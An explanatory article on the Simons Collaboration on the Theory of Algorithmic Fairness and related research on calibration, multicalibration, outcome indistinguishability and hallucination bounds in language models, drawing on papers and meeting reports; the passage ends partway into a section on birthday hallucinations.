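# The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness and the reliability of AI predictions

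## How did a project on fairness come to study whether predictions can be trusted?

The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness is a group of theoretical computer scientists working on mathematical definitions of fairness for algorithms that make predictions about people. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced it in June 2020, with Omer Reingold of Stanford University as director. *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* took cryptography and privacy as models, fields where theorists supplied the basic definitions and practice followed. Starting in January 2021, thirteen principal investigators share $2 million a year for four years, with a possible extension to seven, according to *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021). Early members included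 Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania and Guy Rothblum, then at the Weizmann Institute.

A central dispute in the field was how to define fairness. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program some American courts used to predict re-arrest, overestimated the risk for Black people and underestimated it for white people. Kleinberg and his co-authors soon proved that, outside special cases, no risk score can satisfy two common definitions of fairness at once. The first, calibration, requires scores to match how often the predicted event happens. The second, balance, requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score, whichever group they belong to.

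Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate the clash between calibration and balance with the weather. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. Nobody could have told beforehand which days would be wet, so the forecasts are as good as anyone could ask. Yet they violate balance, because the forecast was 80% on A's dry days and 20% on B's. The four researchers accept that equal error rates are the right goal in some settings, but they chose to keep calibration and make it much stronger. Most of the work described below grew out of that choice.

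### Calibration and what it hides

A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability p, the predicted outcome happens a fraction p of the time. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) show why a user would want this. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so it makes sense to carry the umbrella whenever p is at least 0.1. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would follow this rule, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast should too, because no other rule based on the forecast alone does better.

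Calibration is nonetheless a weak property. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Calibration is also measured on average over everyone, so errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a language model answers 100 medical questions and 100 history questions, and attaches a score of 70% to every answer. If it gets 50 of the medical questions and 90 of the history questions right, it is right 70% of the time overall, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet the score is 20 points too high for medicine and 20 points too low for history. A reader who acts on any answer with a score above 60% will act on all the medical answers, half of which are wrong.

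Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between a score and the success rate of the cases that share it. It is zero for the 200 answers. But if the model scored the history answers 70.1% instead of 70%, the two topics would no longer share a score, and the error would jump to almost 0.2. Gopalan and Hu consider this sensitivity one of the measure's main defects, and much of their survey covers alternatives that change smoothly with the predictions.

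### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a lender. In a poor community where most people would default, a learning algorithm might focus on predicting well for other people and give every resident the same low score. The score is calibrated for the community as a whole, but residents who would have repaid can't get loans. Checking calibration by race or sex will not find them. The researchers therefore include every group that a simple computation can identify, such as any combination of four attributes. They do not require calibration on all possible groups, because that would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no finite sample can support.

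A later and slightly more general form of the definition uses auditors: functions that look at a case x and its prediction f(x) and return a number between −1 and 1. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, whose theorem connects the property to ordinary training, call a predictor multicalibrated for a class of auditors if every auditor c in the class satisfies

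|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

Here y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, E is the average over all cases, and γ is the largest error to be tolerated. For the auditor that returns 1 on medical questions and 0 on the rest, the 50 right answers each contribute 0.3 and the 50 wrong ones each contribute −0.7. These sum to −20, and dividing by all 200 cases gives −0.1. The history auditor gives +0.1. An auditor that returns 1 on everything gives 0, which is why checking overall calibration did not reveal the problem.

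The value 0.1 is the 20-point gap multiplied by medicine's share of the questions, which is one half. For a topic with 1% of the questions, the same gap would produce 0.002, which is below most tolerances. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of auditors, and it is weaker for smaller groups.

If the auditors can see x but not f(x), the condition weakens to multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome in every group. Suppose the model scored half of its medical answers 100% and the other half 0%, and half the answers in each set were correct. The average score on medicine would be 50%, matching the share of correct answers, so the medicine auditor would find no error. An auditor that also sees the scores could pick out the medical answers scored 100% and find that half of them are false.

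Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a procedure that produces a multicalibrated predictor, published with the definition in 2018:

1. Start with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone, or with the output of an existing model.
2. Within each group, sort the members into bins according to their current prediction, and skip bins that hold too few people.
3. In each remaining bin, compare the average prediction with an estimate of the true rate from the data.
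4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in that bin by the difference, cutting off at 0 and 1.
5. Go round again until no bin fails, then give everyone in the same range of predictions that range's average.

Because the groups overlap, repairing one can worsen calibration in another, but the loop must still end. Each repair lowers the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, and that distance cannot fall below zero. The maximum number of repairs depends on the tolerance, the bin width and the size of the smallest group, not on the number of groups. On the 200 answers, the procedure lowers the medical scores to 50% and raises the history scores to 90%. The average squared gap between score and outcome drops from 0.21 to 0.17.

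This also explains why the protection, unlike many other fairness conditions, barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected model's squared error exceeds the original model's by at most a small multiple of the tolerance, and that any large change the procedure makes is an improvement.

Because the bins depend on the current predictions, the procedure repeatedly queries the same data, and a naive version would soon fit the noise. To prevent this, the procedure uses differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any answer reveals about single records. It submits its guess and learns the estimate only if the guess is clearly off. Finding a group for which the predictions fail is harder to speed up. In general, it is as difficult as agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that fits noisy labels, and cryptographic assumptions rule out fast general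 methods for that problem. The procedure also does not remove the effects of past discrimination from the data. If discrimination has lowered a group's wages, a multicalibrated score will accurately reflect the resulting default risk.

### Outcome indistinguishability

A patient's 70% chance of surviving five years is hard to interpret because the patient goes through those years only once. When a model uses a whole genome, no other patient has the same record, so nobody can count how often identical patients survive. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with an idea from cryptography. It keeps the real patients but replaces each real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the model's prediction. If no test in a given class can distinguish the real records from the simulated ones, then no test in that class can refute the predictions.

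Formally, a distinguisher A reads a record and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every A in the class, the probability that A outputs 1 differs by at most ε between real and simulated records. The two-topic model fails this test. If A outputs 1 exactly when the question is medical and the answer is right, it outputs 1 on 25% of the real records and 35% of the simulated ones.

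By design, the definition depends on the observer's abilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which half the population is certain to have a positive outcome and half is certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. A prediction of 1/2 for everyone is far from the truth in each case, but it is the best description of that world available to anyone with limited computing power.

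The paper defines four levels of access for the observer, using the example of a medical board auditing a survival predictor. With no access, the board sees only patient files and outcomes. With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the files. Oracle access lets it run the predictor on patients it chooses, and code access lets it read the program itself. For closely matched classes of groups and tests, no-access indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and sample-access indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration.

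The upper two levels have no such counterpart, and they require much larger predictors. With sample access, the predictor need only be larger than the tests it must pass by a factor of about 1/ε². With oracle access, 1/ε² appears in the exponent in the paper's construction. "Outcome Indistinguishability" also shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the predictor's size must grow faster than any polynomial in every construction. The paper therefore argues that where courts rely on risk scores, auditors should be able to query the program, because a record of its past predictions supports only the weaker tests.

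Gopalan and Hu place ordinary calibration at the lowest level of the same scheme. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its predictions paired with real outcomes have the same distribution as its predictions paired with simulated outcomes. At this level, the observer sees the score but nothing about the case. If the observer also sees which groups the case belongs to, the condition becomes multicalibration. Seen this way, fairness to groups is one instance of a more general requirement that an observer with a certain amount of information cannot tell real outcomes from those simulated using the model's probabilities.

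### From fair predictions to reliable ones

Two results made that observation relevant even to users of predictions who have no interest in fairness. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that training normally fixes a loss function, the penalty for each kind of error, before anyone knows what the predictions are for. A model of infection risk may help decide who can take a walk and who can work in a nursing home, and the consequences of a mistake are very different in the two cases. An omnipredictor is a single model that serves a family of loss functions. Each user applies a simple rule to its output, essentially the rule that would be best if the predicted probabilities were true. The user then does almost as well as with the best model for their loss function from a benchmark class.

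The authors prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet a mild smoothness condition. This is surprising because the definition of multicalibration doesn't involve a loss function. They also show that the result can fail for non-convex losses and against slightly richer benchmark classes. Multicalibration needs a lot of data and may be stronger than omniprediction requires. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts how later researchers obtained omnipredictors from calibration and multiaccuracy together, a less demanding combination.

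Roth made the connection to trust explicit in a talk at the collaboration's 2024 meeting. He proposed calling predictions trustworthy if the people who use them do best by acting as if they were correct. The technical work behind the talk is in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023). Full calibration would give users this assurance, but the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of quantities being forecast, and so does the difficulty of calibrating them.

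They avoid this problem by considering what the user will do with the forecast. If she has ten possible actions, the predictions need to be unbiased only on ten sets of occasions, one for each action they would lead her to take. She then has no "swap regret", meaning that she could not have gained appreciably by replacing one action with another every time she took it. This holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes, and for many users at once, provided the designer knows their possible aims in advance and their payoffs are linear in the quantities predicted.

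By Roth's definition, whether a prediction is trustworthy depends on who is using it. The 70% score is trustworthy for a reader who cannot see a question's topic, but not for one who can, because she would do better to ignore the score on medical questions. Noarov and colleagues can make predictions trustworthy for her too by adding topics to the list of cases in which predictions must be unbiased, but someone has to think of including topics first.

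### The collaboration's meetings

The annual meetings shifted in the same direction, starting with work in medicine. At the first meeting, in February 2022, Noam Barda and Noa Dagan described their work for Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation. Widely used risk models for heart disease and bone fractures were accurate on average but wrong for subgroups, and the multicalibration procedure improved them considerably, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022*. Early in the pandemic, before Israel had records of individual COVID-19 patients, the same procedure helped them build a mortality predictor from rough group statistics published in China. Clalit used it to decide whom to warn and whom to test first, which had little to do with fairness. The Simons Foundation's *2023 Annual Meeting* report announced a spring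 workshop titled "Multi-Group Fairness and the Validity of Statistical Judgment". By the time of the foundation's *2024 Annual Meeting* report, multicalibration had become a research effort larger than the collaboration itself.

Funding acknowledgments partly show how much of that effort belongs to the collaboration. The original multicalibration paper predates the collaboration and credits other funders. *Outcome Indistinguishability* lists collaboration funding for four of its five authors. Reingold acknowledges it for *Omnipredictors*, Roth for the work on decision making, and Lunjia Hu for the survey with Gopalan. Their co-authors often worked in industry, at VMware and Microsoft for *Omnipredictors* and at Apple for the survey. Much of the later research on language models comes from company researchers whose documented tie to the collaboration is a shared tool, a past co-author or an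 invitation to speak.

The 2025 meeting emphasized generative AI. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* report lists talks by two speakers from OpenAI, neither of them about calibration. Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of *Omnipredictors*, spoke about whether ChatGPT treats its users fairly. Boaz Barak spoke about training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

The collaboration returned to that subject in February 2026, when Charlotte Peale of Stanford spoke on the limits of calibration as a measure of uncertainty. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Annual Meeting* programme also included Sarah Cen on evidence and audits in AI cases, and Natalie Collina on a doctor who consults an AI system. Collina showed that the doctor and the system, each knowing things the other does not, can reach better predictions together than either could alone. She also found that when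 AI providers have interests of their own, competition between several of them can, under certain conditions, serve the doctor as well as one perfectly aligned provider would. The next meeting is due on 4 and 5 February 2027. The Simons Foundation's *2027 Annual Meeting* listing names Kleinberg, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Simon Marshall of Google DeepMind among the speakers, but does not yet give the titles of their talks.

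## Does training a network to minimise loss also make it multicalibrated?

The procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects a model after training. Training itself usually means adjusting a model to minimise some loss, such as the squared loss, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Squared loss and log loss, the usual choice for neural networks, are both proper losses, meaning that a predictor does best on average by reporting the true probability. For neural networks, there is a theorem that minimising loss also brings calibration and multicalibration, though it assumes far more data and computing power than anyone has. For simpler models, minimising loss can fail to bring either.

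Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data, is the standard counterexample. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which half the people have outcome 0 and a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1 and x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No S-curve can match these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss climbs steadily through the middle. It gives a person at x = 0.9 a score of nearly 80%, although the true chance is 50%. Predicting 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, but the loss would be higher. Levelling out the middle of the best curve would lower its loss, but logistic regression can only fit S-curves.

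### The theorem and its proof

A neural network with extra nodes (the simple units that make up a network) can include such a correction, because the correction is itself a small computation. Błasiok and colleagues, the same four researchers with Adam Tauman Kalai, used this fact to prove a theorem about the auditors that a network of k nodes can compute. For any positive number α, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated against those auditors, with error at most √(α + ε). The theorem holds even if the network's predictions are far from the true probabilities, whereas earlier results of this kind required them to be close. Lunjia Hu, one of the five, acknowledges funding from the Simons collaboration.

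The proof starts from a network f and an auditor c that detects an error of size β, meaning that the average of c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x)) is β. Expanding the square shows that adding β · c(x, f(x)) to every prediction lowers the squared loss by 2β² minus β² times the average of c². This reduction is at least β² because c lies between −1 and 1. Clipping the new predictions to between 0 and 1 cannot increase the loss.

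The 200 answers in the previous section were all given a score of 70%, but 90% of the history answers were right and only 50% of the medical ones. If an auditor returns +1 on history and −1 on medicine, each topic contributes 0.1 to β, so β is 0.2. The correction brings both topics to their true rates in one step, and the loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a drop of exactly β². If the auditor instead returns 1 on medicine and 0 on history, it detects an error of only 0.1 in size. The correction then lowers the medical scores to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.015, slightly more than the guaranteed 0.01.

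The corrected predictor is also a neural network, not much larger than the original. It has the original n nodes, k more to compute the auditor, and two to clip the output to between 0 and 1. So if an n-node network fails an auditor by β, some network with n + k + 2 nodes has a loss at least β² lower.

Such a large improvement is possible at only a few network sizes. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow, and it always lies between 0 and 1. In a sequence of sizes spaced k + 2 apart, at most 1/α steps can therefore lower it by more than α. There are k + 2 such sequences, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions where adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best loss by more than α. At any other size, the added nodes lower the best loss by at most α, and the network was already within ε of the best loss for its own size, so β² is at most α + ε.

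### What the bound is worth

Suppose the auditors have k = 1,000 nodes and α is 0.01. At most 100,200 sizes are exceptional, and at any other size a network with the lowest possible loss has a multicalibration error of at most 0.1. But this error is weighted by group size, so the gap within a group can be as large as 0.1 divided by the group's share of cases. For a group that makes up 10% of cases, the bound is 1, which every predictor satisfies.

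Keeping that group's error to at most 0.05 requires an overall error of at most 0.005. This requires α = 0.000025, which allows about 40 million exceptional network sizes. Someone who picks a size at random from the first billion has at most about a 4% chance of hitting an exception, but the theorem guarantees nothing to someone choosing among networks of under 40 million nodes. The guarantee is even weaker for people in the group who share a particular score, because they make up a smaller part of the population.

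The exceptions disappear if n is allowed to vary and the network is chosen to minimise the squared loss plus a size penalty of α · n/(k + 2). Adding k + 2 nodes raises the penalty by exactly α, so if an auditor could lower the loss by more than α, a larger network would have had a lower total. The chosen network is therefore multicalibrated with the same error as before, and it has at most (k + 2)/α nodes. Błasiok and colleagues compare the penalty to the cost of running a large model, which already gives companies a reason to prefer smaller ones.

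The bound on the number of bad sizes is probably close to the best this argument can give. The proof uses only the fact that networks can absorb corrections, and juntas, which are functions that depend on a small number of their inputs, can absorb them too. For juntas, the researchers construct a case in which the number of bad sizes matches their upper bound up to a constant factor, even for multiaccuracy. A sharper theorem for neural networks would need to use another property of networks.

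The larger gap is between the theorem's assumptions and real training. The theorem describes networks that reach nearly the lowest possible loss on the whole population. It does not show that gradient descent, the step-by-step method that practitioners use, finds such networks, or how much data that would take. It also does not help anyone choose k. Błasiok and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that optimisation alone ensures fairness, because multicalibration is only one notion of fairness and cannot protect a group that the model's inputs do not identify. The practical lesson they draw is that a team checking groups for miscalibration is not working against its accuracy target, since every violation is also an opportunity to lower the loss.

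### Calibration as the absence of easy improvements

The paper with the logistic regression example gives an exact link between loss and calibration on average, but not within groups. It measures miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average that η(f(x)) · (y − f(x)) can have for any function η that takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the score. This limit on how fast η changes avoids the jumps of expected calibration error. If the history answers score 70.1% instead of 70%, smooth calibration error stays below 0.001.

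Błasiok and colleagues compare the smooth calibration error with the largest reduction in squared loss possible from adjusting the scores with an equally gradual function. The reduction is at least the square of the error and at most twice the error, so a model is nearly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss much. Suppose all 200 answers had a score of 80% and the smooth calibration error was 0.1. Lowering every score to 70% would reduce the loss from 0.22 to 0.21, and this reduction of 0.01 is exactly the square of the error. A similar result holds for log loss, with the adjustment applied to the network's output before it is converted into a probability.

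The result suggests why only some neural networks are calibrated without special effort. A few extra layers can represent a gradual adjustment to a network's predictions, so a well-trained deep network should already include any such adjustment that would reduce its loss. This reasoning concerns the loss on new cases. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so an adjustment could barely reduce their training loss even when it would greatly reduce their loss on new images, and many were badly calibrated. Large language models are mostly trained on each piece of text once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. The paper describes this explanation as a heuristic, because nobody has proved that gradient descent finds every easy improvement.

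### From single predictions to text

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, but people read whole passages. Small errors in each prediction could add up to text that is easy to tell from real text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that minimising next-token log loss can prevent this for one type of network. They use distinguishers similar to those of outcome indistinguishability. Each distinguisher receives the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. For the trained model, the average output of any distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time differs by at most ε between the two sources.

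The proof follows the same plan as the multicalibration theorem. If a distinguisher has an advantage of a, the model can lower its next-token loss by at least a²/4k by giving less probability to the continuations the distinguisher flags. Such a gain is possible at only a limited number of model sizes. The training recipe therefore picks a size at random from a large range, minimises the loss, and then does the same for a slightly larger model. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4k, the recipe keeps the first model; otherwise it continues to the next size. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough. The recipe doesn't require finding a distinguisher or knowing which ones exist.

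The required model size grows roughly as the cube of the window length k but does not depend on the length of the document, so errors need not accumulate as the text gets longer. Running time, however, grows exponentially in k, and Cao and Vempala argue that this is unavoidable for some texts. For example, each training document might state a large number and then its prime factors. A small distinguisher can check the answer by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, but researchers believe no fast algorithm can find the factors. If so, a model that runs in reasonable time will fail the test on large numbers, however well it was trained. The theorem also covers only recurrent neural networks, which process text in order while updating a running memory, and not the transformers behind most current language models. Its guarantee is also relative to the training text, which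 may itself be wrong.

### Calibration over the meaning of answers

Probabilities for single tokens do not directly give the probability that an answer is right, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. They take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group matches the correct answer.

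The researchers expected base models, which have only learned to predict text, to be calibrated, and their reasoning extends the argument about easy improvements. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by slightly reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer. To do so, it must be able to estimate, before producing the first token, how likely it is to give that answer. Calibration should therefore fail when the model cannot predict its own answer. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement exists. The rest of the argument is only partly proved. They assume that training makes any improvement that is easy to learn, and they prove that the relevant improvements are easy to represent when the model can predict its answers.

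More than 650 experiments support the predictions. They tested models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, hard factual questions, school arithmetic and competition-style mathematics. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones.

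Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often broke this calibration, and the resulting models were typically overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers did not. This fits the theory, since learning from examples minimises a proper loss and learning from preferences does not.

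Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made even base models poorly calibrated in mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On school arithmetic, a model's most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more frequent than the alternatives, so its measured confidence was too low. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The better an add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was.

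These findings are the best evidence that ordinary training produces calibration in language models, but they are not evidence of multicalibration. The study checks each of the four question sets separately, which would reveal a model that was overconfident on arithmetic and underconfident on trivia. It does not check groups of questions within a set, so errors in different groups could still cancel out. Its theory also excludes questions unlike the training data, such as those built around popular misconceptions. The theory does not predict calibration for most assistants in use today, because they have gone through post-training and reason before they answer.

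### Tests on deployed and benchmark models

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration directly in models that output a single probability. They ran correction procedures more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. On most of the tabular datasets, correcting simple neural networks brought little or no improvement for the worst-off group, which is consistent with the theorem for neural networks. But the same was true of random forests and logistic regression, which the theorem does not cover. Models that were poorly calibrated to begin with improved a lot. When naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was used on medical survey data, the procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cut the worst group's error from 0.287 to 0.104. The worst group's error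 also fell for larger networks on images and text, from 0.07 to 0.02 in the best case.

Much of this did not require multicalibration. Isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts scores without changing their order or using group information, reduced the naive Bayes error to 0.122. It also did better than the group-based procedures on a set of online comments. Those procedures were sensitive to their settings and needed data that could otherwise have been used for training. On mortgage data, the setting that was best for the worst group reduced accuracy by about 2%. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the older methods first.

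Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) came to a different view in *MCGrad* after using multicalibration at Meta. Engineers give their method a list of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. The method then trains a set of decision trees to correct the model, using the features and the model's current prediction as inputs. It repeats this on the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round does not reduce that loss, the method leaves the original model unchanged.

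MCGrad runs on hundreds of Meta's models and produces more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores groups, it did significantly better on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7%, expected calibration error for 86%, and a measure of how well the model picks out positive cases for 76.7%. A second round with 65 models gave similar results. The median gain in log loss was only 1.4% in the first round and 0.9% in the second, but the median calibration error fell by more than half. Some models got worse, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers setting up the training and test data inconsistently.

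Tax and colleagues report that isotonic regression was not competitive and that better multicalibration did not reduce accuracy. They say both results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues. The type of model does not explain the difference on public data, because the benchmarks for MCGrad start from logistic regression, one of the models for which Hansen and colleagues found little to gain. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets had at most about 200,000 cases, while MCGrad achieved its largest reduction in multicalibration error, 93%, on a dataset of 3.2 million people, and reduced the error by only 3% on one of 11,000.

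The production figures do not include errors by group, but they are still evidence of systematic error. A correction can lower log loss on new data only if the original model made a systematic error that the correction, used as an auditor, would detect. Most of the Meta models therefore had room for improvement that their training had missed, and the theorem's main assumption did not hold for them.

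Researchers are still working on more efficient ways to correct predictions. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies an obstacle, which is that standard procedures repeatedly round predictions to a fixed set of values. MCGrad avoids the rounding, but it handles only yes-or-no outcomes, can do harm when the data change after training, and has not yet been tried on text.

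## Must a well-calibrated language model hallucinate?

Base language models tend to be well calibrated. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model trained on a finite amount of text must make up a certain share of the facts it produces, even if all of its training text is true. These plausible but false statements are called hallucinations. The result applies to models that imitate text, and a model that can decline to answer need not hallucinate at this rate.

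The hallucination papers are not documented as the Simons collaboration's work, although Kalai has worked on multicalibration and spoke at the collaboration's 2025 meeting. Santosh Vempala acknowledges a Simons Investigator award, a separate grant from the same foundation.

### The argument from unseen facts

A language model spreads its probability over all the statements it could produce, so calibration needs a new definition. Kalai and Vempala ignore wording and consider only the piece of information in each text, which they call a factoid, whether it is true or false. The model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the factoids it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the model calibrated.

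The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts. One example in the paper is what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn its rules.

Some arbitrary facts will always be missing from the training text. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, because if we remove one example at random, its fact is new to the remaining examples only if it appeared once.

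Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty famous people account for 800 of the mentions, and 200 other people have one each. The estimate is 200 out of 1,000, so about 20% of birthday mentions in new text should be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the training text.

A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would give no probability to statements that make up 20% of real text, so its miscalibration would be at least 20%. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% probability to birthdays that are not in its training text. The training text does not show which of these birthdays are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to hallucinations.

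The exact bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − q, is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/q − √(6 ln(6/q)/n)

Here M is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, C is the miscalibration, and n is the number of training documents. The number s measures how rare facts are, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. The proof assumes that documents are independent samples, each containing at most one factoid, and that all these factoids are true. It also assumes that, given the training text, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and are expected to be equally common in real text. Without the assumption of equal expected frequency, the third term is n times larger.

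At 99% confidence, the last term is about 6.2/√n, which is tiny for a large training set. The third term is also tiny for references to articles, because false combinations of author and title vastly outnumber real ones. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the formula gives no information about a 20% rate.

### Generating and classifying

A later argument removes this weakness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare generating statements with sorting them into valid and invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from real text, which is assumed to be true, and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The researchers prove that

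error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a falsehood, and V is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and in real text.

The proof covers the two ways to fail the test, which are accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth. Each falsehood that the model accepts has a 1/(2E) chance of being drawn for the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice as high. Truths that the model rejects are twice as common in real text as in the test, because only half the test comes from real text. If δ is zero, the model generates rejected statements as often as they occur in real text. At most V/E of its output can be rejected truths, since there are at most V of them and the model generates each with probability at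 most 1/E. The other rejected statements it generates must be false.

In the birthday example, the model fails to recognise the 20% of true statements it has never seen. These statements make up 10% of the test, and doubling this gives an error rate of about 20%.

The full theorem also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of facts are seen once in 100 million training examples, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% confidence. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The researchers also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a model that imitates them learns how often other people abstain rather than when it lacks the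 answer.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after ordinary training, because otherwise the loss could easily be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of all accepted statements together.

### How a model can avoid hallucinating

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the inequality on models that never hallucinate. A perfect copy of the true distribution has no calibration gap, but it recognises nearly every truth. A model that always answers "I don't know" recognises almost none, but its calibration gap is close to 1. A model that only recites its training text also avoids errors, but it has a 20% calibration gap in the birthday example.

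The 2024 paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A database of answers combined with a calculator could answer some questions correctly and decline the rest. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

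Abstaining conflicts with calibration if calibration means imitating text, but not if it means having accurate confidence in an answer, which is what Nakkiran and colleagues measured. A base model that spreads its guesses over all 365 dates is almost always wrong, but its low confidence in each date is accurate. A model can therefore hallucinate constantly and still be well calibrated in the second sense.

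An uncalibrated model can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and very few are, almost every new statement the model produces will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not help if the model continues to produce new statements. The argument applies only to arbitrary facts, since a model that has learned arithmetic can produce new sums that are correct.

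The bound also does not explain every error that people call a hallucination. Country capitals appear so often in training data that almost none appear only once, and models rarely get them wrong. But article references are also usually repeated across websites and CVs, and models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such information poorly. They attribute letter-counting errors to the same cause. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

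### Why small tests miss false birthdays

Cao and Vempala's theorem seems to contradict this, because it shows that next-token training can make a model's output indistinguishable from its training text. If real text contains only true birthdays and 20% of the birthdays in the model's output are false, checking the dates should distinguish the two. The following resolution is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in either paper.

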